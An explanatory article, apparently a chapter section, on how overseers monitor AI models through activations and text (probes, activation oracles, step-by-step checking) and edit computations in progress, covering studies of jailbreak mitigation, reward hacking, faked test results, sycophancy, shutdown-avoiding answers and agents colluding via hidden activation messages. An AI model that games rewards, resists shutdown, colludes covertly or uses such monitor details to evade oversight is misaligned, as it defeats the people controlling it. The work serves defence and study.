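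The developers then run each prompt through the model and save one layer's residual vector at every token position. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle, but the best depth varies with the model and the task, so it makes sense to try several. A probe can also read a single position, such as the last token of the prompt, where attention can bring in information from all earlier tokens.

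For each saved vector h, a linear probe computes a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a fixed offset. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1. With h = (2, 1), w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.2, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, and p is about 0.71. The training loss is −ln 0.71 ≈ 0.34 if the prompt was an attack and −ln 0.29 ≈ 1.24 if it was harmless. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss and does not change the language model. The 0.71 is a true probability only if attacks are as common in real traffic as they were in the training data, which they almost never are.

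The developers still have to choose a threshold above which the system acts. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. They measured performance on a test set that shared no prompts with the training or validation sets. They kept long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and automatically generated attacks out of the training data, so the test showed how well the probes worked on unfamiliar material. Probes trained from different random starting points varied a good deal, and the team recommends training many and keeping the ones that do best on the validation set.

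### From token scores to one verdict

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, which the monitor must combine into one decision. The obvious method, averaging, fails when an attack takes up a small part of a long prompt. Suppose most tokens score −1 and the threshold is 0. One prompt contains an attack in which ten consecutive tokens score 8, while another is harmless but has a single token that also scores 8.

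| Pooling method | Prompt with the attack | Harmless prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.91 | −0.99 | Misses the attack |
| Highest single token | 8 | 8 | Catches it, with a false alarm |
| Highest moving average, each new token weighted 50% | 7.99 | 3.5 | Catches it, with a false alarm |
| Highest mean of any ten consecutive tokens | 8 | −0.1 | Correct on both |

The ten-token window does best here because the example suits it. If an attacker's request instead left one suspicious token in every fifty, the window would miss it, but a monitor using the single highest token score would catch it.

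Pooling can also be learned. An attention probe weights each token according to that token's activation, so it can concentrate on the relevant part of a prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that these probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. They got better results by using the highest token score instead of the weighted average, or by taking attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and using the highest. Training on long prompts addresses the problem more directly, but it took over ten times the resources for similar results.

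### Small error rates at scale

When a monitor acts on the highest token score, every token is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold. Over an answer of 2,000 tokens, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Reducing false alarms to 1% of answers would take a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000 per token. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a subject. A harmless essay on computer viruses might set off hundreds of alarms, while a thousand cooking questions might set off none. The share of answers flagged is therefore usually lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give, but the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same users, such as security professionals. Developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on whole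 sessions of real traffic.

When misuse is rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if its per-session error rates are low. If 1,000 of a million sessions are bad, a probe that detects 93% of bad sessions and falsely flags 5.5% of harmless ones will catch 930 bad sessions and flag 54,945 harmless ones. Only about 1.7% of its flags would be correct, so blocking every flagged session would be a bad policy.

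Now suppose a language model reads the text of each flagged session. It confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the results depend on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
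| Text review of every session | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Probe, then text review | 837 | 1,099 | 43% |
| Probe, then text review that wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless sessions | 837 | 5,495 | 13% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. A harmless session that sets off the probe probably looks dangerous to a reader too, so the reviewer will make more mistakes on flagged sessions than on ordinary ones. The arrangement still works fairly well. The reviewer reads 55,875 sessions instead of a million, but it lets through 93 bad sessions that the probe had caught.

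### Probes in commercial use

The DeepMind system differs slightly in using two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes alone performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as text monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

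The improvement over Flash alone, if it is real, means that the probe was correct on some prompts that Flash misjudged. If Flash were right whenever the probe was, combining them could save money but could not beat Flash.

These findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The study covers only prompts and only one domain, cyber misuse. It gives no detection rates from live traffic, and its methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

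Anthropic has studied probes for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations against written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic papers, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks with little compute. The moving average in the table above comes from the 2025 paper, which also studied sending uncertain cases to a larger model. Anthropic's work and OpenAI's activation classifiers for cyber abuse suggest that activation monitoring has become a fairly ordinary part of defending against malicious users, but evidence that it can catch a misaligned model comes almost entirely from laboratory experiments.

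### Activation oracles

Probes require new labels and more training for each new question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of the activations without being asked a specific question.

In the design that Anthropic describes, the oracle usually begins as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, the number of the layer that the activations came from, and a question. The program adds one saved activation to the oracle's residual stream at each placeholder, near the bottom of the stack, and the oracle then writes an answer. It learns to do this from three kinds of training task:

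- **Hidden instructions.** The target model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the target tends to behave.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment, from the target's activations on that text.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives an activation and predicts the words that came before or after it. This needs no human labels, so developers can produce as many examples as they like.

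Anthropic tested the oracles on four auditing tasks. In one, the target model had learned to play the game Taboo, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. An auditor gave the oracle activations from the start of the model's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the tasks. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the target to reveal its secret. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned any secrets, so they had to generalise to a changed model.

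An oracle's answer may still come from the oracle's own reasoning. In Anthropic's example, the target model may have noticed several clues that a user is Irish without concluding that they are, and an oracle could read the clues and draw the conclusion itself. The answer would be correct about the user but would misreport what the target model had concluded. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can do so little computation of its own.

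The problem is worse when the oracle can reconstruct the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion: the oracle recovers the words around an activation and answers from them, as any reader of the transcript could. Context prediction trains this skill. Suppose a model writes that it will check whether a number is divisible by seven, stops, and starts again. Asked why, the oracle replies that the model was unsure about divisibility, but it may only have recovered the word "divisible". A fairer test would change the earlier reasoning so that the model stops for a different reason, keep the same tokens at the positions the oracle reads, and see whether its explanation changes.

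Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage this through the training data. They had another language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations. Replacing the old question set with this one raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. With their other changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers instead of one, the score reached 0.435. The new oracles give more specific answers but still "hallucinate frequently".

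Asking the same question repeatedly helps to identify unreliable answers. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter is useful to an auditor who can discard four-fifths of the cases, but live monitoring requires a decision on every case. Agreement also doesn't reveal an error when all ten answers rest on the same mistaken inference from the text.

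Some oracle failures have come from a badly placed threshold. On a test for sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it answered "no" to nearly everything. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no", they found an AUROC of 0.83, so the activations did carry a strong signal. The amount of input also matters. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The target model scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

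That advantage does not appear everywhere. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked a model for details about the film *Her*, and three of the fourteen it gave were wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. This is a single example, which they presented as an anecdote. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training, but the oracles consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe on a set of narrower tasks. Like natural language autoencoders, oracles have to generate text for each answer, so they suit audits better than constant monitoring.

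### Detecting reward hacking during generation

A monitor on activations could in principle raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. The share of hacking examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

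Their monitor first passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it as a combination of a few active features. A linear classifier then estimates the probability of reward hacking at each token. The researchers trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions, then applied it to versions trained on 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% hacking data. The average probability rose with the share of hacking data in all three families, though Qwen levelled off at the higher shares.

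To check individual answers, Wilhelm and colleagues compared the activation monitor with GPT-4o, which judged the finished text. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed versions. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, because its verdicts served as the correct answers. The activation monitor was counted as wrong whenever the two disagreed, so the experiment could not show that it outperformed GPT-4o.

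There is also some doubt about what the classifier learned. Its labels recorded which version of the model produced each activation, so every token from the 100% version counted as hacking, even if it involved no hacking. Fine-tuning could also change the activations in other ways, such as by altering the model's style, and the classifier might detect those changes instead. Its score could rise with the share of hacking data in either case. The classifier's agreement with GPT-4o on individual answers is better evidence that it detects hacking, but not conclusive.

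The timing varied by model family. In Llama, the probability started high and fell as the chain of thought went on, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A rule that stopped generation early might therefore work on Llama but miss most cases in Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their monitor averages over the whole reasoning passage, or the whole answer if there is no written reasoning, to produce one classification. They showed that the signal is often present early, but not how many false alarms would result from acting on it then.

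### Checking text one step at a time

A text monitor can also check each step as the model writes it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested eight language models as monitors on 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and other language models had identified the first false step in each flawed solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound ones it passes. The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 when they read whole solutions and 0.614 when they saw one step at a time with later steps hidden. The share of errors they located exactly fell from 26% to 20%.

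A single flag marked the whole solution as wrong, so false alarms could accumulate over steps as they do over tokens. For example, a monitor with an independent false alarm rate of about 16% per step would flag about 82% of sound ten-step solutions. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also flagged about 82% of sound solutions when it worked step by step. Repeated checking can't be the cause, though, because the same model flagged 92% when it read them whole. The published averages imply that the monitors as a group flagged about 35% of sound solutions either way. Most of the decline came from missed errors, which rose from 38% to 42%.

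Accumulating false alarms remain a danger for any monitor that checks often, but this experiment provides little evidence of how large that danger is. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the conditions differ in more than timing. The strongest monitor, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 97% of sound solutions even when it checked every step, which suggests that a monitor's quality matters more than how often it runs. The flaws were also ordinary physics mistakes, so the results may not apply to deliberate sabotage.

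The study's main result comes from giving text monitors the correct final answer, which raised their balanced accuracy to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where a monitor can find the flaw by comparing two answers. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged those solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. A benchmark that gives a monitor the correct answer can therefore make it look much better at following an argument than it is.

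### When the reasoning is latent

Text monitors should be least effective when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four kinds of model derived from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. One kind answers directly, one writes out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in activations. CODI is trained mainly to reach the right answer, while SIM-CoT is also trained to match each latent state to a written reasoning step.

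The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1,020. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors were given only the version with the hint and had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. Since the hints were correct, a monitor could not succeed just by detecting wrong answers. The original models followed hints at very different rates, and some hardly at all, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them to follow hints. This makes the comparison fairer, but the behaviour is artificial.

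The table gives the AUROC of two monitors on datasets that neither was trained on. The text monitor is a fine-tuned language model that reads what the monitored model wrote, and the probe reads activations at the answer.

| How the model reasons | Maths: text monitor | Maths: probe | Social questions: text monitor | Social questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
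| Writes its reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

On maths, the probe is slightly ahead throughout, and the text monitor does fairly well even when it has only an answer to read. On social questions, the probe has a large lead in three rows but drops almost to chance in the fourth, where it does worse than the crude rule of flagging every answer that matches the hint, which scores 0.63. The same probe scores about 0.25 higher on questions like those in its training data, so a developer who tested it only on such questions would not have seen the problem.

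Ferreira and colleagues traced the text monitor's success on maths to visible contradictions. When the model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Answers to everyday questions can be justified in many ways, so the model could usually write something that supported the hint. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The text monitors in the physics study also did well when the conclusion visibly contradicted the reasoning.

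Translating the latent states into words helped on maths, but on everyday questions SIM-CoT's built-in decoder kept repeating the same useless phrase about "people". The probe relied mostly on the token that contains the answer. It could still stop that answer from reaching the user, but its success does not show that a monitor could have caught the problem earlier, during the latent reasoning.

### Reading a copy of the computation

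Anyone with the weights and the full transcript can recompute a standard model's activations, so a monitor could work from a later rerun. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the rerun has to match the original computation, using four Qwen and Gemma models with 12 to 32 billion parameters and written reasoning switched off.

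Their monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model under study. The weights stay inactive until the conversation ends, when the program switches them on and prompts the monitor to say whether the answer would have been different without the user's hint. The monitor answers using the stored keys and values of the whole conversation. As a check, the researchers pushed one model's residual stream either forwards or backwards along a random direction. The monitor learned to identify which way, although nothing in the text revealed it.

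They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation to predict what had happened in the original. The conversations came from online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words with an extra system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same words packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
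| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the gap between the scores of the two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's own untrained reply to the question | 0.64–0.80 |

The original computation had a small advantage of at most 0.014 over the best altered version. For the smaller Gemma model, the advantage was about 0.004, and the confidence interval included zero. The advantage was larger on conversations where rewording the post changed what the model would have answered without the hint. In these cases the decision depends on fine details of the input, so it makes sense that an approximate copy of the computation would lose more.

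Even the "original" in this study was a replay of the exact tokens, and a monitor trained on live computation performed almost identically. Reading the activations of an unedited run later should therefore barely reduce accuracy.

All the trained monitors in the table used the model under study, so the results do not show how well a separate language model would have done reading the same text. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones. A second experiment, on an AI agent that reviews code and may encounter planted instructions, gives another reason for caution. For the smaller Gemma model, the gap between the two answer scores had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly above the full monitor's 0.80. Developers should try such simple baselines before building anything more complicated.

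### Combining the two

Two monitors complement each other when they miss different bad sessions, and comparing their AUROCs doesn't show whether they do. Suppose a text monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and a probe catches 70%. If their misses are independent, flagging a session when either one fires catches 94%. If the probe catches only sessions that the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 80%, and the probe can only add false alarms. Developers need to count how many bad sessions each monitor catches that the other misses, at a false positive rate they can tolerate.

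For misuse by outside users, the case for combining probes with language models is strong, mostly because it costs less than having a language model read every prompt. A probe can check every prompt, and a language model can read the few that are uncertain. The language model can also point to the passage that led it to flag a prompt, which helps a human reviewer decide, while a probe gives only a score. The evidence from Gemini suggests that the combination may also be more accurate, but it comes from one company and one kind of misuse.

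When the model itself misbehaves, activation monitors are most useful where its text reveals little, as with Ferreira's social questions. The probe that failed on SIM-CoT shows why a developer shouldn't simply switch to activations when written reasoning disappears. Latent reasoning makes the probe more necessary, but it also removes the written reasoning that developers could check the probe against.

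The source of the labels limits what a probe can add. If developers train a probe to reproduce a text monitor's verdicts, it may become a faster or cheaper substitute, but they can't use those verdicts to tell whether it catches cases the text monitor misses. Ferreira and Oldfield avoided this problem by running each model with and without the hint and taking the labels from its behaviour. This works because an experimenter can remove a hint. Sandbagging is harder to label. Developers can train or instruct a model to underperform and use those runs as examples, but they must then assume that deliberate underperformance nobody asked for looks the same in the activations.

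## How an overseer changes a computation in progress

When a monitor flags an activation partway through a forward pass, the overseer can stop the model, or edit the activation and let the model continue. Stopping requires only the monitor, while editing also requires finding an edit that changes the harmful behaviour and little else, which is harder than finding a good monitor.

### Editing or stopping

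One argument for editing is that a model may already represent the harm in a request and still comply. If so, the overseer only has to strengthen that representation, without teaching the model anything new.

Editing also lets useful work continue. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database when a monitor detects signs that it is about to fake a test result. Stopping the agent could leave the records half moved, while an edit that suppressed only the faking would let it finish the job honestly. The benefit is larger when most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a probe that screens a million sessions, because a mild edit might still give most wrongly flagged users a nearly normal answer.

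An edit is also an experiment, because suppressing a signal tests whether it causes the behaviour. Stopping the model gives no such information.

The main advantage of stopping the model is that the overseer knows what will happen. A refusal is the same whichever activation triggered it, while an edited model produces new text that somebody has to check for damage from the edit.

Stopping a run also preserves evidence. An investigator can recompute the activations of an unedited run, but not those of an edited one unless the operator recorded exactly what it changed and where. An edit also hides what the model would have done next. This matters most when the problem may lie in the model itself. A developer whose model has begun to fake test results needs to know why, and an edit that prevents the faking each time without alerting the developer could hide a serious fault for months.

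An operator can get some of the benefits of both stopping a run and editing it by saving the stored keys and values, stopping the live run, and trying the edit on a copy. The user still has to wait, but this preserves the original evidence and lets the developer learn whether the edited signal mattered.

### Three edits and a gate

An overseer who edits during the pass repeats the same loop for each token:

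1. Read. Run the model up to a chosen block and compute a score from the activations.
2. Gate. Compare the score with a threshold, and leave the activations alone if it is below.
3. Edit. Change the residual vector.
4. Run the remaining layers, which now work from the changed vector.
5. Check the result before releasing it, and fall back on the unedited output or a refusal if something looks wrong.

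Most edits to an activation h are variations on three formulas. Let v be a vector of length one in the direction of a concept, and let s = v · h be the activation's score along it. Fixed addition gives h′ = h + av, where a negative a pushes the activation away from the concept. Removal subtracts the whole component along v, so h′ = h − sv. Capping subtracts only the excess over a limit c, so h′ = h − max(0, s − c)v.

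Suppose h = (2, 3), v = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 2. The score is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6, so the gate opens. Capping subtracts 1.6v, removal subtracts 3.6v, and the fixed edit in this example subtracts 5v. The last column of the table shows what each edit would do without the gate to a harmless activation of (1, 0.5), which scores 1.

| Edit | (2, 3) becomes | New score | (1, 0.5) becomes, without a gate |
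|---|---|---|---|
| Capping at 2 | (1.04, 1.72) | 2 | (1, 0.5) |
| Removal | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0 | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Subtracting 5v | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | (−2, −3.5) |

With the gate, the harmless activation stays at (1, 0.5) in every row. Capping leaves it unchanged even without the gate, because the formula has no effect below the limit.

Subtracting 5v overshoots zero and leaves a score of −1.4, which the later layers may respond to as a strong signal for something else. The right size for a fixed addition depends on how far the activation already points along v, which varies from token to token. Removal adjusts to this, but it is based on zero being a normal score. If ordinary text scores about 1, removal creates an unusual activation too. Removal also leaves almost nothing of (2, 3), because that vector lies nearly along v. In a residual stream of several thousand numbers, a single direction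 usually accounts for a much smaller share of the activation.

The gate and the edit can use different directions, and even different layers. The gate can be a classifier that reads several layers to decide when to act, while the edit uses whichever vector changes the behaviour best. The gate has the same false alarms as any other monitor, but here a false alarm alters the answer instead of causing a refusal.

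### Recognising harm without refusing

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models register harm and comply anyway. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues studied seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a small classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the activation at the prompt's last token. Then they disguised harmful requests that the models had refused. Disguises that changed the apparent meaning of the request cut refusals by 41%, but the middle-layer classifiers' performance fell by only 6%. The researchers describe this as a gap between recognition and enforcement.

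Liu and colleagues also compared the activations of each original request with those of its disguised version, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the similarity stayed fairly steady through the middle layers and dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 for disguises of this kind. They conclude that the last layers override the earlier safety signal. But the drop could also occur because the last layers prepare the next word. A refusal starts with different words from a compliant answer, so the activations would have to diverge there whatever caused the model to comply instead of refusing.

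"Recognition" may also be too strong a word. The harmful training examples were 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home, so much of what the classifiers learned may be subject matter. Liu and colleagues say their results do not show that a model understands malicious intent. On a Llama model, the classifiers flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, but the benchmark contains only jailbreak prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a harder test that mixed tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, a detector that combined several layers had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.78 across six models. Asking the model to judge the text did better on four of the six.

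Even if the gap is real, it supports reading activations more than editing them. Liu and colleagues tested no edits. They suggest using the detector, which adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt, to trigger a refusal before the model writes anything. A classifier reliable enough to trigger an edit is usually reliable enough to trigger a refusal, which is simpler. Editing is more useful when the signal is too uncertain to justify a refusal or when a refusal would waste a lot of work.

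### Choosing what to edit with a sparse autoencoder

A common way to find a steering vector is to average the activations on examples of a behaviour, average them again on examples without it, and subtract. The result contains everything that differs between the two sets, including style and subject matter. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to separate these. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

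z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Each feature adds to the reconstruction along its own direction, a column of W₂, so an overseer can change a few features without changing the others. After training, researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it, but some features have no clear meaning.

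Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used publicly available autoencoders to defend four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the features at the words of a harmful request when it appeared alone and when it appeared word for word inside a jailbreak prompt. Because the words are identical, any difference must come from the surrounding jailbreak. They used a statistical test to pick out features that shifted consistently across 2,020 such pairs, and their defense pushes those features back towards their values in the plain request.

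The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so the researchers add back whatever it lost. If Δ holds the shifts for the selected features, with zeros elsewhere, and α is the strength, then

h′ = W₂(z + αΔ) + b₂ + (h − ĥ) = h + αW₂Δ

The second step follows because W₂z + b₂ is ĥ, which cancels and leaves only the addition of a fixed vector, αW₂Δ. The developer can calculate this vector once and then discard the autoencoder, so the edit takes almost no computation to run. The method has no gate, so it adds the same vector whether the user is attempting a jailbreak or asking for a recipe.

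Assogba and colleagues tested the edit on thirteen kinds of jailbreak, although they had selected the features using only five. For a given loss of usefulness, it made all four models safer than a vector computed from ordinary activations did. It also preserved general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but an operator cannot adjust its strength after training.

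The main drawback was that instruction-following fell roughly in line with the gain in safety, while scores on a test of general knowledge often barely moved. This makes sense because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to obey an unusual instruction, and a model that resists those may also ignore a user who wants the answer in exactly three paragraphs. The edit has no gate, so this drawback affects every user.

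Strong protection usually required changing tens or hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts that adjusted only a handful had disappointing results. How the researchers chose the features also mattered. When they dropped both the word-for-word comparison and the statistical test, Llama-3.1-8B scored high on safety but low on usefulness. A model too damaged to answer coherently will also fail to give a harmful answer, so a safety score is not informative on its own.

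### Knowing when to edit

A gate should limit these drawbacks to the cases that need an edit, provided its signal rises when the model is about to misbehave. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested whether it does, using the reward-hacking monitor from Wilhelm and colleagues' earlier work. They had the fine-tuned models control agents in a text-based environment and added tempting shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The table shows the results for Qwen.

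| Training mixture | Average monitor score | Share of actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| No hacking examples | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% hacking examples | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% hacking examples | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% hacking examples | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Only hacking examples | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely exploited anything, and the one with the lowest score did so more often than three of the others. A gate based on this score alone would therefore interfere most with a version that rarely exploits anything. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that leads to an exploit only if the situation allows it. They predicted the agent's next action better when they added facts about the situation, such as the previous action, and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For undesirable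 actions in general, the monitor score alone beat random ranking by 0.020 on a measure of precision and recall, and the score combined with this information beat it by 0.164.

Wilhelm and Kao subtracted a multiple of the reward-hacking direction, either at every step or only when a gating score passed a threshold. Editing at every step produced the largest reductions. It lowered the reward that agents collected without really succeeding by 2.0 points on the version with 10% hacking data and by 2.2 points on the version with 50%. Gated editing was more selective but did not work consistently. Gating is the obvious way to limit side effects, but it also lost some of the benefit, as one would expect from a gate that opens at the wrong times. They present these as selected results and do not claim to have a ready-to-use defence.

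*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) put much stricter conditions on the edit. The model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, read short scenarios and chose between two answers labelled A and B. In the shutdown scenarios, one answer accepted the shutdown (STOP) and the other left the process running (KEEP). Nothing was at stake, and a preference for KEEP does not show that the model wants to survive.

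Davaripour calculated the direction from the gradients of the gap between the scores for KEEP and STOP. Averaging over 24 training scenarios gave a direction v that raises KEEP relative to STOP. The edit subtracts a fraction a of the activation's own length along it:

h′ = h − a‖h‖v

The permitted fractions were 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The activation (2, 3) in the earlier example has a length of about 3.6, so the largest edit would subtract about 0.72v, far less than the 5v that overshot.

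A classifier first reads three layers to determine whether the scenario concerns a shutdown. If it does and the model's answer is KEEP, the program tries the five strengths from weakest to strongest. It accepts the first one that changes the answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP and leaves the total probability of A and B almost unchanged. The last condition rejects edits that work only by disrupting the model. If none passes, the program keeps the original answer.

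The held-out test had 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 controls, each with the answers in both orders. The classifier detected 72 of the shutdown scenarios. Across both orders of those 72, the model preferred KEEP 84 times out of 144, and the edit changed two of those 84 answers. In both cases, the model had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the opposite order, so the edit probably changed a decision that was already close. The edit never worked when the scenario involved shutting down some other process.

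No answer changed on the controls, which Davaripour counts in the method's favour. But the classifier misclassified only eight control scenarios as shutdowns, which gave 16 chances for an unwanted edit. At the success rate seen in the shutdown scenarios, about 0.4 changes would be expected, so zero is weak evidence that the method is selective. The program also needs the letter that means STOP to check the edit, so in a task this simple it could output that letter without steering the model. The checks would be more useful for a task where an overseer can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

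### Replacing messages between agents

In some multi-agent systems, one model passes activations directly to another, which is faster than writing text. One such design, LatentMAS, reportedly uses 50–80% fewer tokens and runs three to seven times as fast as agents that communicate in text. A text monitor can observe the agents' actions but can't read these messages. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies how the operator of such a system could detect and remove harmful ones.

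The test was a simulated auction in which some bidders had instructions to keep prices down. The researchers supplied a vector designed to make low bids more likely and told the receiving agent to expect a private signal, so the agents did not invent the code themselves. For each suspicious message, the monitor checks whether the vector is unusual compared with ordinary messages and whether it changes the receiver's bid. It tests the second by comparing the receiver's bidding probabilities with those in a matched run where the message was blocked or harmless. A sparse autoencoder then helps identify which features look out of place.

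When both agents used the same model family, the combined monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.993, counting collusion in ordinary text as well as in activations. When they used different families, the average was 0.854. In the larger auctions, with 25 to 100 bidders, comparing bids with and without the message was enough alone to separate the cases perfectly. But to get the matched run for this comparison, a real operator would have to run the receiver a second time and would need to know what a harmless message should have looked like.

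The operator intervenes by replacing the suspicious message with the one from a harmless version of the same situation. If the operator selects the sender, it reruns the sender's whole decision with a neutral prompt. Kaur and colleagues compared this with adding written instructions not to collude. They counted a bid as low if it was at most 5 credits above the starting price, and they measured recovery by how far the receivers' bidding probabilities returned to normal.

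| Intervention | Change in low bids, percentage points | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the colluding agents | −2.0 | 12.4% |
| One written instruction to all agents | −29.5 | 2.9% |
| Replacement for a quarter, instructions for the rest | −16.2 | 34.7% |
| Replacement for half, instructions for the rest | −28.3 | 70.1% |
| Replacement for three-quarters, instructions for the rest | −39.0 | 93.0% |
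| Replacement for all | −47.3 | 100% |

Kaur and colleagues point out that the 100% in the last row is true by construction, because the intervention substitutes the same harmless runs that define normal bidding. The result confirms that the software works. The intervention also removes the instruction to collude from the senders, which editing the message alone would not do. In the second row, a general instruction prevented many of the low bids but did not bring the bidding back to normal, so an operator who counted only low bids would have greatly overestimated its effect.

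Replacing the message is worth the effort if the agents need the private channel for legitimate work. Otherwise, the operator can block the message and make the agents communicate in text, which a text monitor can read.

### Why edits go wrong

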